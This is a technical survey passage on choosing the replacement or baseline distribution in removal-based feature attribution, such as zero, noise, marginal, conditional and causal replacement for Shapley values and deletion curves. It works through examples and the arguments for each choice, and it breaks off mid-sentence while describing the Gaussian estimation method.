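# Choosing the baseline distribution in feature-attribution and ablation tests of neural networks

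## What a removal test is and why the gap must be filled

Feature attribution techniques estimate how much each part of an input, such as a pixel in a photograph, a word in a sentence or a column in a table of patients, contributed to a machine-learning model's output. Many of them use a form of ablation. They remove some parts of the input, keep the others, and compare the model's output before and after. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, identified 26 methods that work this way, including SHAP and LIME, two of the most widely used. A longer version, *Explaining by Removing* (2020), traces the reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares two cases that are alike except for one circumstance and attributes any difference in the result to that circumstance.

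*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of a dog in its owner's arms. If we could remove the owner, the change in the output would show how far the classifier depended on there being a person in the picture. But we can't simply delete the owner's pixels, because a trained network is a function with a fixed number of arguments. A convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, needs a number at every pixel and computes with whatever number it gets, and no number makes it ignore a pixel. Zero doesn't work because in an image it is usually black, and many objects are black. In tables, the meaning of zero is often arbitrary, as Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) note in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*. For example, the same column can code men as 0 or as 1.

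Practitioners therefore put something in the gap. Jain and colleagues list the usual fillers for images, which include black, a random colour, random noise and a blurred copy of the region, and they see no clear justification for treating any of these as a good approximation of absence. Black is popular because of a rule of thumb that inputs near zero are neutral for a simple model. The rule gives little guidance when the model adds constant terms or when the black covers only part of the image. A few models can run with part of the input missing, such as a vision transformer, which handles an image as a set of patches and can leave some out. For most networks, though, a removal test has to replace whatever it removes, and the result depends on the replacement.

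### The value function and the reference distribution

Let f be the trained model, with a single number as its output, such as the probability it assigns to "dog". Let x = (x1, …, xd) be the input under study and N the set of all d input components. The kept inputs are a subset S of N, and x_S stands for their values. The remaining components are the removed inputs, and their new values R come from a reference distribution q. The value function is the model's average output over those draws:

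v(S) = E[ f(x_S, R) ], with R drawn from q.

If S contains everything, nothing needs replacing and v(N) = f(x). If S is empty, v(∅) is the model's average output on replacements alone. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, use this one equation for fixed, marginal and conditional replacement, changing only q, and noise fits it equally well. The main choices are these:

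- A fixed baseline b puts all the probability on one point, so that v(S) = f(x_S, b). Common values are zero, black, grey and the mean of each input.
- Noise replacement draws each removed input from a distribution that ignores the data, for instance a uniform one over the input's whole range: q(r) = ∏ u_i(r_i), the product running over the removed inputs.
- The product of marginals draws each removed input from its own frequencies in the data, separately from all the others: q(r) = ∏ p(r_i).
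- The joint marginal draws all the removed inputs together, as they occur in some record of the data: q(r) = p(r). The removed inputs keep their relations to one another and lose their relation to the kept ones.
- Conditional replacement draws them from the records that fit what remains: q(r) = p(r | x_S).

Here, unqualified "marginal replacement" means replacement using the joint marginal. Names vary across the literature. Marginal replacement is often called "interventional". Chen and colleagues explain that the intervention is on the number that enters the program, not the thing in the world that the number describes. Conditional replacement is also called "observational" or "on-manifold". Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, use "joint-marginal" for the product of marginals, so a paper's formula is a safer guide than its label.

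Blurring fits the scheme poorly because it removes inputs incompletely. Covert and colleagues require that v(S) not depend on the removed inputs' original values, but a blurred patch is a coarse copy of the pixels it covers, so something as large as a mountain remains visible.

Marginal and conditional replacement can both be computed from a table of records. Marginal replacement copies the kept values from x into every row and averages the model's outputs. Conditional replacement discards every row that disagrees with x on the kept inputs and averages the outputs over the remaining rows. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes this conditional procedure for training data. The two methods agree in general only when the inputs are statistically independent, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) observes. Real inputs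 seldom are, and researchers disagree about which distribution is then right.

### One model, four answers

Different choices can give different results even for a model with two inputs. Let f(x1, x2) = x1 AND x2. Suppose the two inputs are always equal in the data, like two sensors on the same door, with 80% of records at (1,1) and 20% at (0,0). The input to explain is x = (1,1), for which the model outputs 1. If we keep x1 and replace x2, the output equals the replacement because x1 is 1, so v({1}) is the probability that the replacement is 1.

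With a zero baseline, that probability is 0. The number comes from a single comparison, which shows what the model would output if the second input were switched off.

Uniform noise gives 0.5, the share of the second input's settings for which the output stays at 1, counting each setting equally. This value depends only on the function, not on how often each setting occurs in practice.

Marginal replacement gives 0.8. If someone overwrote the second input with the value from a randomly chosen record and left the first alone, how often would the model still output 1? In ten typical records, this procedure produces eight copies of (1,1) and two of (1,0), a combination the data never contain. (The product of marginals gives 0.8 as well, since only one input is missing.)

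Conditional replacement gives 1, because it excludes the two records with x1 = 0, and x2 is 1 in all eight that remain. Someone who knows that x1 = 1 and how the data are distributed, but has not looked at x2, would expect this output.

Merrick and Taly treat the reference as part of the question because they hold that people explain an outcome by contrasting it with another outcome. If grading software gives an essay a B+, they suggest drawing the references from essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than from all the essays. A fixed baseline also determines what the output is compared with. Sarpong and Commey take the function x1·x2, which equals AND when the inputs are zeros and ones, and explain its output at (1,1) with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's gradients along the straight line from a baseline to the input. With the baseline (0,0), each input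 gets half the credit, but with (1,0), the second input gets all of it because it is the only one that changed.

### Keep-only tests and removal tests

Researchers use v(S) in two kinds of test. A keep-only test checks whether a part is sufficient by replacing everything else and seeing whether the output is preserved. A removal test checks whether the part is necessary by replacing only that part and seeing whether the output falls. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines both properties with a tolerance ε. A set S is ε-sufficient if v(S) lies within ε of f(x). It is ε-necessary if the output without it, v(N∖S), lies within ε of v(∅), the average output when nothing is kept. Both definitions hold only relative to a stated reference distribution. Much other work uses a looser notion of necessity and reports only the drop, f(x) − v(N∖S).

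The tests can pick out very different parts of the same input because evidence is often redundant. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) compares the smallest region of an image that alone allows a confident classification with the smallest region whose removal prevents one. In a photograph of seals, the sufficient region was a small patch showing part of one animal's face and whiskers. Even a person would find it hard to recognise, but the classifier still gave "seal" more than 90% confidence. The region that had to be removed to prevent a confident classification was far larger because it had to include the evidence from all the seals.

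In the AND example, keeping only x1 is the same operation as removing only x2, so v({1}) is used in both tests. With a zero baseline, x1 does not suffice at all, and removing x2 reduces the output to zero. With conditional replacement, x1 suffices completely, and removing x2 leaves the output unchanged, as does removing x1, by symmetry. Uniform noise and marginal replacement fall in between, with drops of 0.5 and 0.2. The strict definition of necessity gives an odd result in the marginal case. Removing x2 lowers the output to 0.8, which is also v(∅), the model's average output over the data, so x2 counts as fully necessary even though removing it lowers the output by only 0.2.

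### Shapley values

The effect of adding an input depends on what is already there. With a zero baseline, adding x1 when x2 is missing changes the output by 0, and adding it when x2 is present changes the output by 1. The Shapley value averages over such contexts. It comes from game theory, where it divides a joint gain among players. Chen and colleagues picture a company whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up, and which wants to pay each of them according to their contribution. For input i,

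φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the probability that, if one adds all d inputs in random order, exactly the members of S come before i. So φ_i is the average rise in v at the moment when i joins, and the values of all the inputs add up to f(x) − v(∅).

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that no other formula meets all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes v gets nothing, and the shares combine linearly when games do. The proof takes v as given. Sundararajan and Najmi stress that it therefore does not single out one attribution for a model, because different ways of building v from f yield different Shapley values.

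With two inputs there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

φ_1 = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1,2}) − v({2}) ].

The first half is how much x1 adds on its own, as in a keep-only test, and the second is how much the output drops when x1 is removed and x2 stays. For the zero baseline this gives ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.5. The two inputs play identical roles, so φ_2 always equals φ_1 here.

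| Replacement for the AND model at (1,1) | v(∅) | v({1}) = v({2}) | Shapley value of each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Uniform noise | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Product of marginals | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.18 |
| Joint marginal | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Conditional | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 |

The last two rows end at the same value because averaging over the orders in which inputs are added hides a difference between them. Under marginal replacement, the whole 0.2 increase comes from the second input added, whereas under conditional replacement it comes from the first.

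That agreement comes from the example's symmetry. Merrick and Taly also apply the AND function to an asymmetric case, in which a system recommends applicants to a moving company only if they are both male and good at lifting. In their data, half the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are neither male nor good at lifting. For a man who lifts well, conditional replacement assigns 0.028 to being male and 0.472 to lifting. The joint marginal gives 0.05 and 0.45, the product of marginals 0.075 and 0.475, and uniform noise 0.375 each.

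Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating v on all 2^d subsets of the d inputs, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible when d exceeds about 20. For models with more inputs, researchers estimate the values, for example by sampling random input orders.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Researchers also use removal tests to grade attributions from any method. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the two scores now standard for images. The deletion curve replaces pixels in order of attribution, starting with the most important, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction replaced. A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion curve starts with every pixel replaced and restores them in the same order, so a larger area is better. If T is the set of top-ranked pixels at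 some step, the deletion curve plots v(N∖T) and the insertion curve plots v(T). Each point on these curves is a removal test or a keep-only test, so both curves need a filler for the replaced pixels.

Petsiuk and colleagues used different fillers for the insertion and deletion curves. They started insertion from a heavily blurred image because pixels restored to a constant background can form misleading shapes, such as an oval patch that may lead the classifier to predict a balloon. Blurring avoids sharp edges, and it raised the scores of all the methods they compared. For deletion they used a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings and the traces left in the blur.

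The starting image also matters. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the original image and tests the model close to it, while insertion, in that work, started from an all-black image far from the original. It also found that deletion gives better scores to attribution maps that pick out small regions sharply, while insertion gives better scores to more diffuse maps, so a method can rank high on one test and low on the other.

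The choice of filler alone can change these scores a lot. In the AND example, both inputs have equal attributions, so either order of deletion is equally good. With a zero baseline, the output falls from 1 to 0 after the first deletion and stays there, and the area under the deletion curve, with straight lines between the points, is 0.25. Uniform noise gives outputs of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, for an area of about 0.56. Marginal replacement gives 1, 0.8 and 0.8, for an area of 0.85, and conditional replacement gives 1, 1 and 0.8, for an area of 0.95. The model, the input and the ranking are the same each time, so deletion scores obtained with different fillers cannot be compared.

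## The case for drawing replacements independently of what is kept

Defenders of marginal replacement, which draws replacement values without regard to the kept ones, start from the fact that a trained model is a program whose inputs cause its output. To find the effect of one input, an investigator changes it and leaves the others as they were.

*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) applied this reasoning to automated decisions about people. Its example is an earlier version of the moving-company case, in which a hiring system receives each applicant's gender and weight-lifting ability, among other inputs. The two are correlated with each other and with being hired, so an analyst cannot tell from correlations alone which of them the system uses. The answer matters in American discrimination law because a company that selects for lifting ability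 may be able to plead business necessity. Suppose the system approves 20% of women. The analyst overwrites the gender field in every woman's record with a random value, and the number of approvals stays the same. Overwriting the lifting field instead increases women's hiring by 20%. The analyst concludes that gender did not cause the women's low approval rate, despite the strong correlation.

Datta and colleagues draw two records, x and u, independently from the same data, so that the pair has probability p(x)p(u), and copy u's value for input i into x. They define the influence of i as the resulting change in a quantity of interest. If that quantity is the model's output for one person, the influence equals f(x) − v(N∖{i}) under marginal replacement, which is the drop that a removal test measures. Because u is independent of x, the new value is unrelated to the rest of the record, so any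 change in the output must come through input i.

### Setting an input without changing the world

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) restated the argument in terms of Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Pearl distinguishes observing that a variable X has the value x from setting it to x, which he writes as do(X = x). For example, a falling barometer is a reason to expect rain, unless someone pushed the needle down.

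Janzing and colleagues apply this distinction by separating two things that usually have the same value. One is a feature of the real object, such as an applicant's actual lifting ability, which we can call W_i. The other is the number that enters the program, X_i. In normal use X_i = W_i for every input, the real features follow the data distribution p, and the output is Y = f(X1, …, Xd). The derivation then takes three steps:

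1. The intervention do(X_S = x_S) disconnects the kept inputs from the real features and fixes them at x_S. The output becomes Y = f(x_S, X_rest), where X_rest stands for the remaining inputs.
2. The remaining inputs still copy their real features, so X_rest = W_rest.
3. Typing a number into a program does not alter the person it describes. W_rest therefore keeps its ordinary distribution, p(x_rest).

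Averaging over that distribution gives

E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = Σ p(x_rest) f(x_S, x_rest) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ],

which is the value function for marginal replacement. Seeing X_S = x_S would give a different result, because it would narrow the population to people who really have those values, and their other features would follow p(x_rest | x_S).

The argument supports the joint marginal rather than the product of marginals, because the intervention does not change the relations among the remaining inputs. It also requires very little causal knowledge. The result is the same whether lifting ability depends on gender or both depend on something else, because the derivation uses only the causal relation between the program's inputs and its output.

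### Credit for an input the model does not use

Janzing and colleagues show what is at stake with a model that has two inputs and uses only one of them, f(x1, x2) = x1. In the data, each input is a fair coin, and the two coins always match. For the input (1,1) the value functions are:

| Kept inputs | v(S), conditional | v(S), marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | 1/2 |
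| Both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only when x2 is the only input kept. Conditional replacement then draws x1 from records with x2 = 1, where x1 is always 1. Marginal replacement draws x1 from all records, where it is 0 half the time. With conditional replacement, the Shapley value of x2, which the model does not read, is ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 1/4, and x1 also gets 1/4. With marginal replacement, x2 gets ½(½ − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = 0, and x1 gets 1/2, the whole amount by which the output exceeds its average.

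This is consistent with Shapley's condition that a player who never changes v gets nothing, because under conditional replacement x2 does change v, from 1/2 to 1 when it joins an empty set. The condition applies to v rather than to the model, so an input the model ignores can still get a non-zero value. A non-zero conditional Shapley value is therefore not evidence that the model depends on the input, as Sundararajan and Najmi had also pointed out.

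The same thing happens without exact duplicates. Suppose x1 and x2 are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r, and the model is still f = x1. Then v(∅) = 0 and v({1}) = v({1,2}) = x1. Under conditional replacement, v({2}) is the expected value of x1 given x2, which is r·x2. The credits are

φ_1 = ½ x1 + ½ (x1 − r·x2) = x1 − r·x2/2,

φ_2 = ½ r·x2 + ½ (x1 − x1) = r·x2/2.

Suppose a model outputs x1 and ignores x2, and the two standardized inputs have correlation r = 0.9. At x = (1, 1), conditional replacement gives x1 a credit of 0.55 and x2 a credit of 0.45. At x = (0.5, 1), an ordinary pair for such data, the output is 0.5 and x2 gets 0.45 of it. Marginal replacement gives x2 no credit at either point. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) derives the general result for the model β1·x1 + β2·x2. Conditional replacement adds (r/2)(β2·x1 − β1·x2) to the first input's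 credit and subtracts the same amount from the second's.

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two methods on linear models with more inputs. They used simulated Gaussian data with three and ten inputs, some with coefficients of zero, and smartphone motion data from which they repeatedly picked four measurements and predicted one from the other three. They took the correct attribution to be the coefficient times the input's distance from its mean, α_i(x_i − E[X_i]), and marginal Shapley values were closer to it. The comparison adds little to the coin example, because this expression is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model, so any other method was bound to show an error. The experiments measure how far conditional Shapley values depart from the model's coefficients when inputs are correlated.

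### SHAP's definition and its computation

Much of the confusion about which distribution to use goes back to the paper that made Shapley values popular in machine learning. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define SHAP values as the Shapley values of a conditional expectation, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. They then simplify it for computation:

E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ] ≈ E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ] ≈ f( x_S, E[X_rest] ).

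The first simplification, which assumes that the inputs are independent, turns conditional replacement into marginal replacement. The second, which assumes that the model is linear, turns marginal replacement into a fixed baseline at the mean. Lundberg and Lee present the marginal and fixed-baseline versions as approximations to the conditional one. When inputs are correlated, however, the three methods can give different credits even with unlimited data and computing time.

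Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP's approximation, which draws replacement features independently of the ones kept, is the right quantity, and that the mistake is in SHAP's definition, which uses the conditional distribution. They wrote partly to discourage other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional distribution, which they believed would make the software worse.

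One of SHAP's authors came to accept the causal argument and described it in a public GitHub thread, *TreeSHAP is not exact*. A user had started the thread after building a dataset and a one-tree model in which the two inputs were interchangeable, so their Shapley values had to be equal. TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for decision trees, gave unequal values. The SHAP author replied that independence is never true in practice and may look like a terrible assumption, but that causal inference gives a separate reason for breaking the dependence between inputs. The author added that this reason had not made it into the final version of the 2017 paper.

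A later comment in the thread describes a trade-off between being "true to the data" and being "true to the model". Suppose two inputs are perfectly correlated, with x1 = x2 on every record. The models x1, x2 and ½x1 + ½x2 then give the same outputs on all realistic inputs, so those outputs cannot show which input a model depends on. Conditional replacement runs the model only on combinations that occur in the data, so it must give all three models the same credits, split equally between the two inputs. Marginal replacement tells the models apart by running them on records such as (1,0). Only outputs on such implausible inputs can distinguish the models, and whether a network's outputs on them can be trusted is a separate dispute.

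The ambiguity remains in the software. The current SHAP documentation for tree models still has the phrase "SHAP values rely on conditional expectations", but it cites Janzing and colleagues for its "interventional" option, which is marginal replacement using a background dataset. Since version 0.47, this option has been the default if the user supplies background data. Otherwise, the program follows the branches of the trees and weights them by the number of training examples that went down each one. Two analysts can therefore run the same explainer on the same model with default settings and get values based on different reference distributions, so a report of "SHAP values" is incomplete unless it states which option was used.

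### Inputs that are unread but informative

A defender of conditional replacement can answer that the unread coin, x2, should get credit because knowing x2 is enough to know the output for certain. An explanation that gives x2 zero credit omits this.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, show that both sides can be right because "irrelevant" has several meanings. An input is functionally irrelevant if the model can be written without it, so that changing it never changes the output. It is statistically irrelevant if it carries no information about the outcome, and this has two forms: an input may carry no information on its own, or it may carry none beyond what the other inputs already provide. In the coin example, where the outcome is the model's own output, x2 is functionally irrelevant and adds nothing once x1 is known. On its own, though, it is fully informative. (Raskutti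 and colleagues call this last property "marginal" relevance. The name invites confusion, since conditional replacement detects it in the unread coin and marginal replacement does not.)

One of their simulations contains the same situation on a larger scale. Three inputs determine the outcome, each has a noisy copy that does not affect it, and twelve more inputs are pure noise. Ranking inputs by their correlation with the outcome gives the copies substantial importance. Knockoffs measure a different kind of relevance, the information an input adds beyond the others, and they reduce the copies' importance towards zero.

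Raskutti and colleagues also prove that, under two conditions, an input is functionally irrelevant exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond the other inputs. The outcome must be an exact and sufficiently smooth function of the inputs, and the input in question must still vary once all the others are known. The Gaussian example meets these conditions, and x2 is irrelevant in both senses, yet conditional replacement still gives it 0.45. All of that credit comes from the order in which x2 is added before x1. A Shapley value averages over such orders, so under conditional replacement it mixes what an input adds to the others with how well it could substitute for them when they are missing.

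For some purposes, the information carried by an input the model does not read still matters. Demographic parity, a common fairness standard, requires a model's decisions to be statistically independent of a protected attribute such as gender. A hiring system that never receives gender can violate it by selecting on lifting ability. Marginal replacement applied to one applicant's score gives gender zero credit and does not reveal the disparity. Datta and colleagues keep marginal replacement but apply it to the gap between men's and women's approval rates, randomising one input at a time. If the system uses only lifting ability, randomising that input closes the gap, while randomising gender leaves it unchanged. The test thus identifies the input through which the system produces the disparity, which crediting gender through conditional replacement would not do.

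### When real features influence one another

A more serious objection is that, even if explanation is about causes, marginal replacement leaves some of them out. In the real world, changing one feature often changes others. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Causal Shapley Values* that marginal replacement captures only direct effects on the output, and so ignores root causes, such as genetic markers, that act through other features.

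Heskes and colleagues use the value function E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], the same expression that Janzing and colleagues use, but they intervene on the feature in the world rather than on the number entering the program. Setting a feature therefore also affects whatever that feature influences. If the causal relations form a graph without loops or hidden common causes, each removed input is drawn from its distribution given its own causes, with any kept causes held at their set values. A kept input can then change the values drawn for its effects but not those drawn for its causes, whereas under conditional replacement it could change both.

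Heskes and colleagues work through four causal structures that produce identical data. Applied to the Gaussian example, with f = x1, r = 0.9 and x = (1,1), their formulas give the unread input x2 these credits:

| Relation between the inputs | Example | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x2 influences x1 | x2 is season and x1 temperature, in a model of bike rentals | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
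| x1 influences x2 | x1 is season and x2 temperature, in a model of hotel occupancy | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| A hidden cause influences both | a genetic predisposition to both obesity (x2) and sleep apnoea (x1), in a model of hours slept | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Each influences the other | obesity and sleep apnoea worsen each other | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Marginal and conditional replacement each give an answer that stays the same across rows, because neither uses the causal structure. Causal replacement matches conditional replacement where changing x2 would change x1, and marginal replacement where it would not.

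Heskes and colleagues tried this on a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December 2012, and the temperature was about 13 °C on both days. Marginal Shapley values gave nearly the same explanation for both predictions, attributing them mainly to temperature, although 13 °C is cool for October in Washington and warm for December. Causal Shapley values divided the credit between season and temperature, differently for the two days. Heskes and colleagues find this closer to how people explain events, but they leave it to future user studies to confirm.

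Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, had already proposed another way to include causal knowledge. They keep conditional replacement but average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects, so interchangeable inputs no longer have to get equal shares. In a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value, but it had the largest value of any input once age, sex, race and native country had to precede features such as marital status and occupation. The method can be unstable, however. If a model outputs 1 only when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1, each input ordinarily gets a credit of 1/4 for an output of 1. Heskes and colleagues point out that declaring that the first input precedes the second changes the credits to 0 and 1/2, even if the first has no influence on the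 second.

Rozenfeld uses these ordered values to argue for marginal replacement. In the Gaussian example at (1,1), putting x1 first gives credits of 1 and 0, and putting x2 first gives 0.1 and 0.9. Their average is 0.55 and 0.45, the conditional result. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional replacement treats correlation as causation in both directions at once. That doesn't follow from the arithmetic alone, because with two inputs every Shapley value averages over two orders, whatever the value function. The criticism applies to anyone who reads conditional credits as causal effects, but not to someone who reads them as changes in what an observer should expect the output to be.

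Researchers who want explanations to reflect real-world causes have not agreed on a method either. In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that calculating causal Shapley values sometimes involves setting an effect to its observed value while leaving its cause unspecified, even though the cause helped produce that value. They instead assign credit to the arrows of the causal graph, which separates a feature's direct influence on the output from its influence through another feature. Their method requires a causal graph of all the features.

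Heskes and colleagues need only a partial causal order and, for inputs with no order among them, a judgement on whether they are correlated because of a common cause or because they affect one another. If all the inputs belong to one unordered group, their formula reduces to marginal replacement when the inputs share a common cause and to conditional replacement when they affect one another. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph fit the common-cause case, since they resemble each other because the same object and light produced them, and repainting one would not change the next. For image classifiers, then, addressing the causal objection still results in marginal replacement. The objection is stronger for tables where one column describes a cause of another, as with season and temperature.

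## The case for drawing replacements that fit what is kept

Supporters of conditional replacement treat v(S) as a forecast. An observer knows the kept inputs, knows how the data are distributed, and has to estimate what the model will output. Lundberg and Lee's original definition of SHAP, E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], is the best such estimate in a precise sense. For any guess c,

E[ (f(X) − c)² | x_S ] = Var( f(X) | x_S ) + ( E[ f(X) | x_S ] − c )².

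Only the second term depends on c, so the expected squared error is smallest when c is the conditional mean. For the two door sensors, every record with x1 = 1 matches the conditional mean of 1, and none matches the marginal mean of 0.8.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) warn in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations, even when the model is linear. Suppose a model scores the age of an abalone, a sea snail, by adding its length and weight, both standardised and with a correlation of 0.9. One animal is a standard deviation longer than average but of average weight, so its score is 1. Marginal replacement credits length with the whole score and weight with nothing, because the weight is at its mean. An observer who learns the length first would predict a score of 1.9, then lower the prediction to 1 after learning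 the weight. An observer who learns the weight first would predict 0, then raise the prediction to 1 after learning the length. Averaging each feature's effect on the prediction over the two orders gives length 1.45 and weight −0.45. Weight gets negative credit because the animal is light for its length.

*Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes conditional Shapley values as measuring a model's dependence on the information in each input, rather than its algebraic dependence on the input. On this view, crediting an informative input that the model does not use is not a mistake.

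### The argument from the rules of probability

Covert and colleagues argue that conditional replacement is the only choice that agrees with both the data and the rules of probability. A classifier's output f(x) estimates the probability of an outcome y given the full input. They propose reading v(S) in the same way, as an estimate of the probability of y given only the kept inputs. Estimates for different sets S then constrain one another. If q is the assumed distribution of the inputs and r stands for values of the removed ones, the law of total probability requires

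q(y | x_S) = Σ q(r | x_S) q(y | x_S, r) = Σ q(r | x_S) f(x_S, r),

where the sums run over r. Once someone has chosen q, this leaves exactly one possible v(S). Choosing the actual data distribution p gives conditional replacement. Covert and colleagues prove the same result for regression models, with expected values in place of probabilities.

Marginal replacement can give inconsistent probabilities, as the door sensors show. Let the AND model's output be the probability that the door is open. Under marginal replacement, v(∅) is 0.8. The first sensor reads 1 in 80% of records, where v({1}) is 0.8, and 0 in the other 20%, where v({1}) is 0. The average of v({1}) over the records is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.64. A person with these beliefs would put the probability of an open door at 0.8 while knowing that checking the first sensor would, on average, lower it to 0.64. Under conditional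 replacement, the average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, which equals v(∅), as it should.

Some other choices also pass the test, but only for data unlike the real data. The product of marginals gives 0.64 on both sides, which would be coherent if the sensors were independent and disagreed 32% of the time. Uniform noise would be coherent if every input were uniform and independent, and a fixed baseline would be coherent if it were the only input that ever occurred. The joint marginal, which Janzing and colleagues defend, passes only when the inputs are independent.

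The argument depends on reading v(S) as a belief based on partial knowledge. Janzing and colleagues read it as the result of an intervention, and the results of interventions need not average to what happens without them. The figure of 0.64 correctly describes how often the program would output 1 if someone fed in the first sensor's readings at random, unrelated to the second's. Covert and colleagues accept that interventional approaches may be preferable for users who care about the model's mechanism. They also point out that a consistent estimate can be wrong, since a bad model can be perfectly coherent.

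Proponents of conditional replacement also find some support in psychology. In 1982, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that when people imagine how a bad event could have been avoided, they tend to undo its surprising aspects. Conditional replacement likewise gives more weight to alternatives that fit the rest of the case. This may make its explanations feel natural, but it has little bearing on whether they describe a model correctly.

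### Credits as amounts of information

If the model is optimal, so that f(x) equals the true probability p(y | x), conditional replacement gives v(S) = p(y | x_S). Taking logarithms turns this into a quantity from information theory:

log v(S) − log v(∅) = log [ p(y | x_S) / p(y) ].

The right-hand side is the pointwise mutual information between the kept inputs and the outcome, which measures how much less surprising the outcome becomes once the inputs are known. Its average over the data is the mutual information I(Y; X_S). In the earlier example of two matching coins, keeping the unread coin raises the probability of the outcome from 1/2 to 1, which is one bit of information. Keeping both coins also gives one bit, so each coin's Shapley value is half a bit.

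Most of the information-theoretic results that Covert and colleagues derive assume an optimal model, so they hold only approximately for real models. One result that doesn't need this assumption is that conditional replacement can measure how much the kept inputs reveal about a label Z drawn at random from the model's own output probabilities, whether or not those probabilities are accurate.

Frye and colleagues used survey data about drug use to test whether conditional Shapley values match how much each input improves prediction. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict whether a person had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. With so few possible combinations of answers, they could estimate the conditional distributions directly from the records. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the inputs and calculated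 how much accuracy each input added on average. These average gains agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the original forest, averaged over the data. Conditional values can therefore show which inputs improve accuracy without retraining, provided the original model has learned the data well.

In the same experiment, TreeSHAP's values roughly followed the marginal ones, so weighting a tree's branches by training counts is not equivalent to conditional replacement.

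### When every record is unique

Conditional replacement requires p(r | x_S) for every set S, which can rarely be obtained from the data. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the simplest estimate, which uses only the records that match x on the kept inputs, fails when the data are sparse, as they usually are when inputs are continuous.

Take a model f = x1 with three inputs and these three records:

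| Record | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1 | 0.7 | 9.2 |
| B | 1.3 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.9 | 5.1 |

The average output is 2.0, and the output for record A is 4.1. Keeping x2 = 0.7, or any other value from record A, leaves only that record to draw from, so v(S) is 4.1 for every non-empty S. Whichever input is added first is therefore credited with the whole difference of 2.1, and each input's Shapley value is 0.7. This would happen even if x2 and x3 were noise unrelated to x1, because each value is unique to record A and so identifies it.

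Sundararajan and Najmi tried the method on a linear model of diabetes progression, fitted to data on 442 patients with ten measurements each. They report that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data makes all ten attributions identical, although the model uses only three of the measurements.

Smoothing provides more matches by accepting records that are close to x on every kept input, but the attributions can depend on how close they must be. Sundararajan and Najmi tried windows of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, got different attributions, and found no rule for choosing between them. Matches also become scarcer as more inputs are kept. If measurements are independent and normally distributed, about 16% of patients fall within 0.2 standard deviations of the average on any one measurement. Even for a patient who is average on every measurement, that leaves about 11 matches among the 442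 patients when two measurements are kept, and most likely none when five are. A wider window includes more records but weakens the relation between the kept and removed inputs, until every record matches and the method becomes marginal replacement.

The objection applies to the matching procedure rather than to the conditional distribution itself, which gives no credit to independent noise. But because of this objection, analysts have to model the conditional distribution unless they are working with small tables of discrete values. Their explanations then depend on that model as well as on the one they want to explain.

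### Estimating the missing distribution

Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, sort the methods into two families. Methods in the first family estimate a conditional distribution, draw replacement values from it, run the model on each draw and average the outputs.

The nearest-neighbour method of Aas and colleagues is a refined form of smoothing. It measures each training record's distance from x on the kept inputs, allowing for their correlations, and gives closer records more weight. It then selects the closest records that together account for, say, 95% of the total weight, and copies the removed inputs' values from them.

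The Gaussian method assumes that all inputs follow a joint normal distribution, with means μ and covariances Σ estimated from the data. The removed inputs then also follow a normal distribution, with

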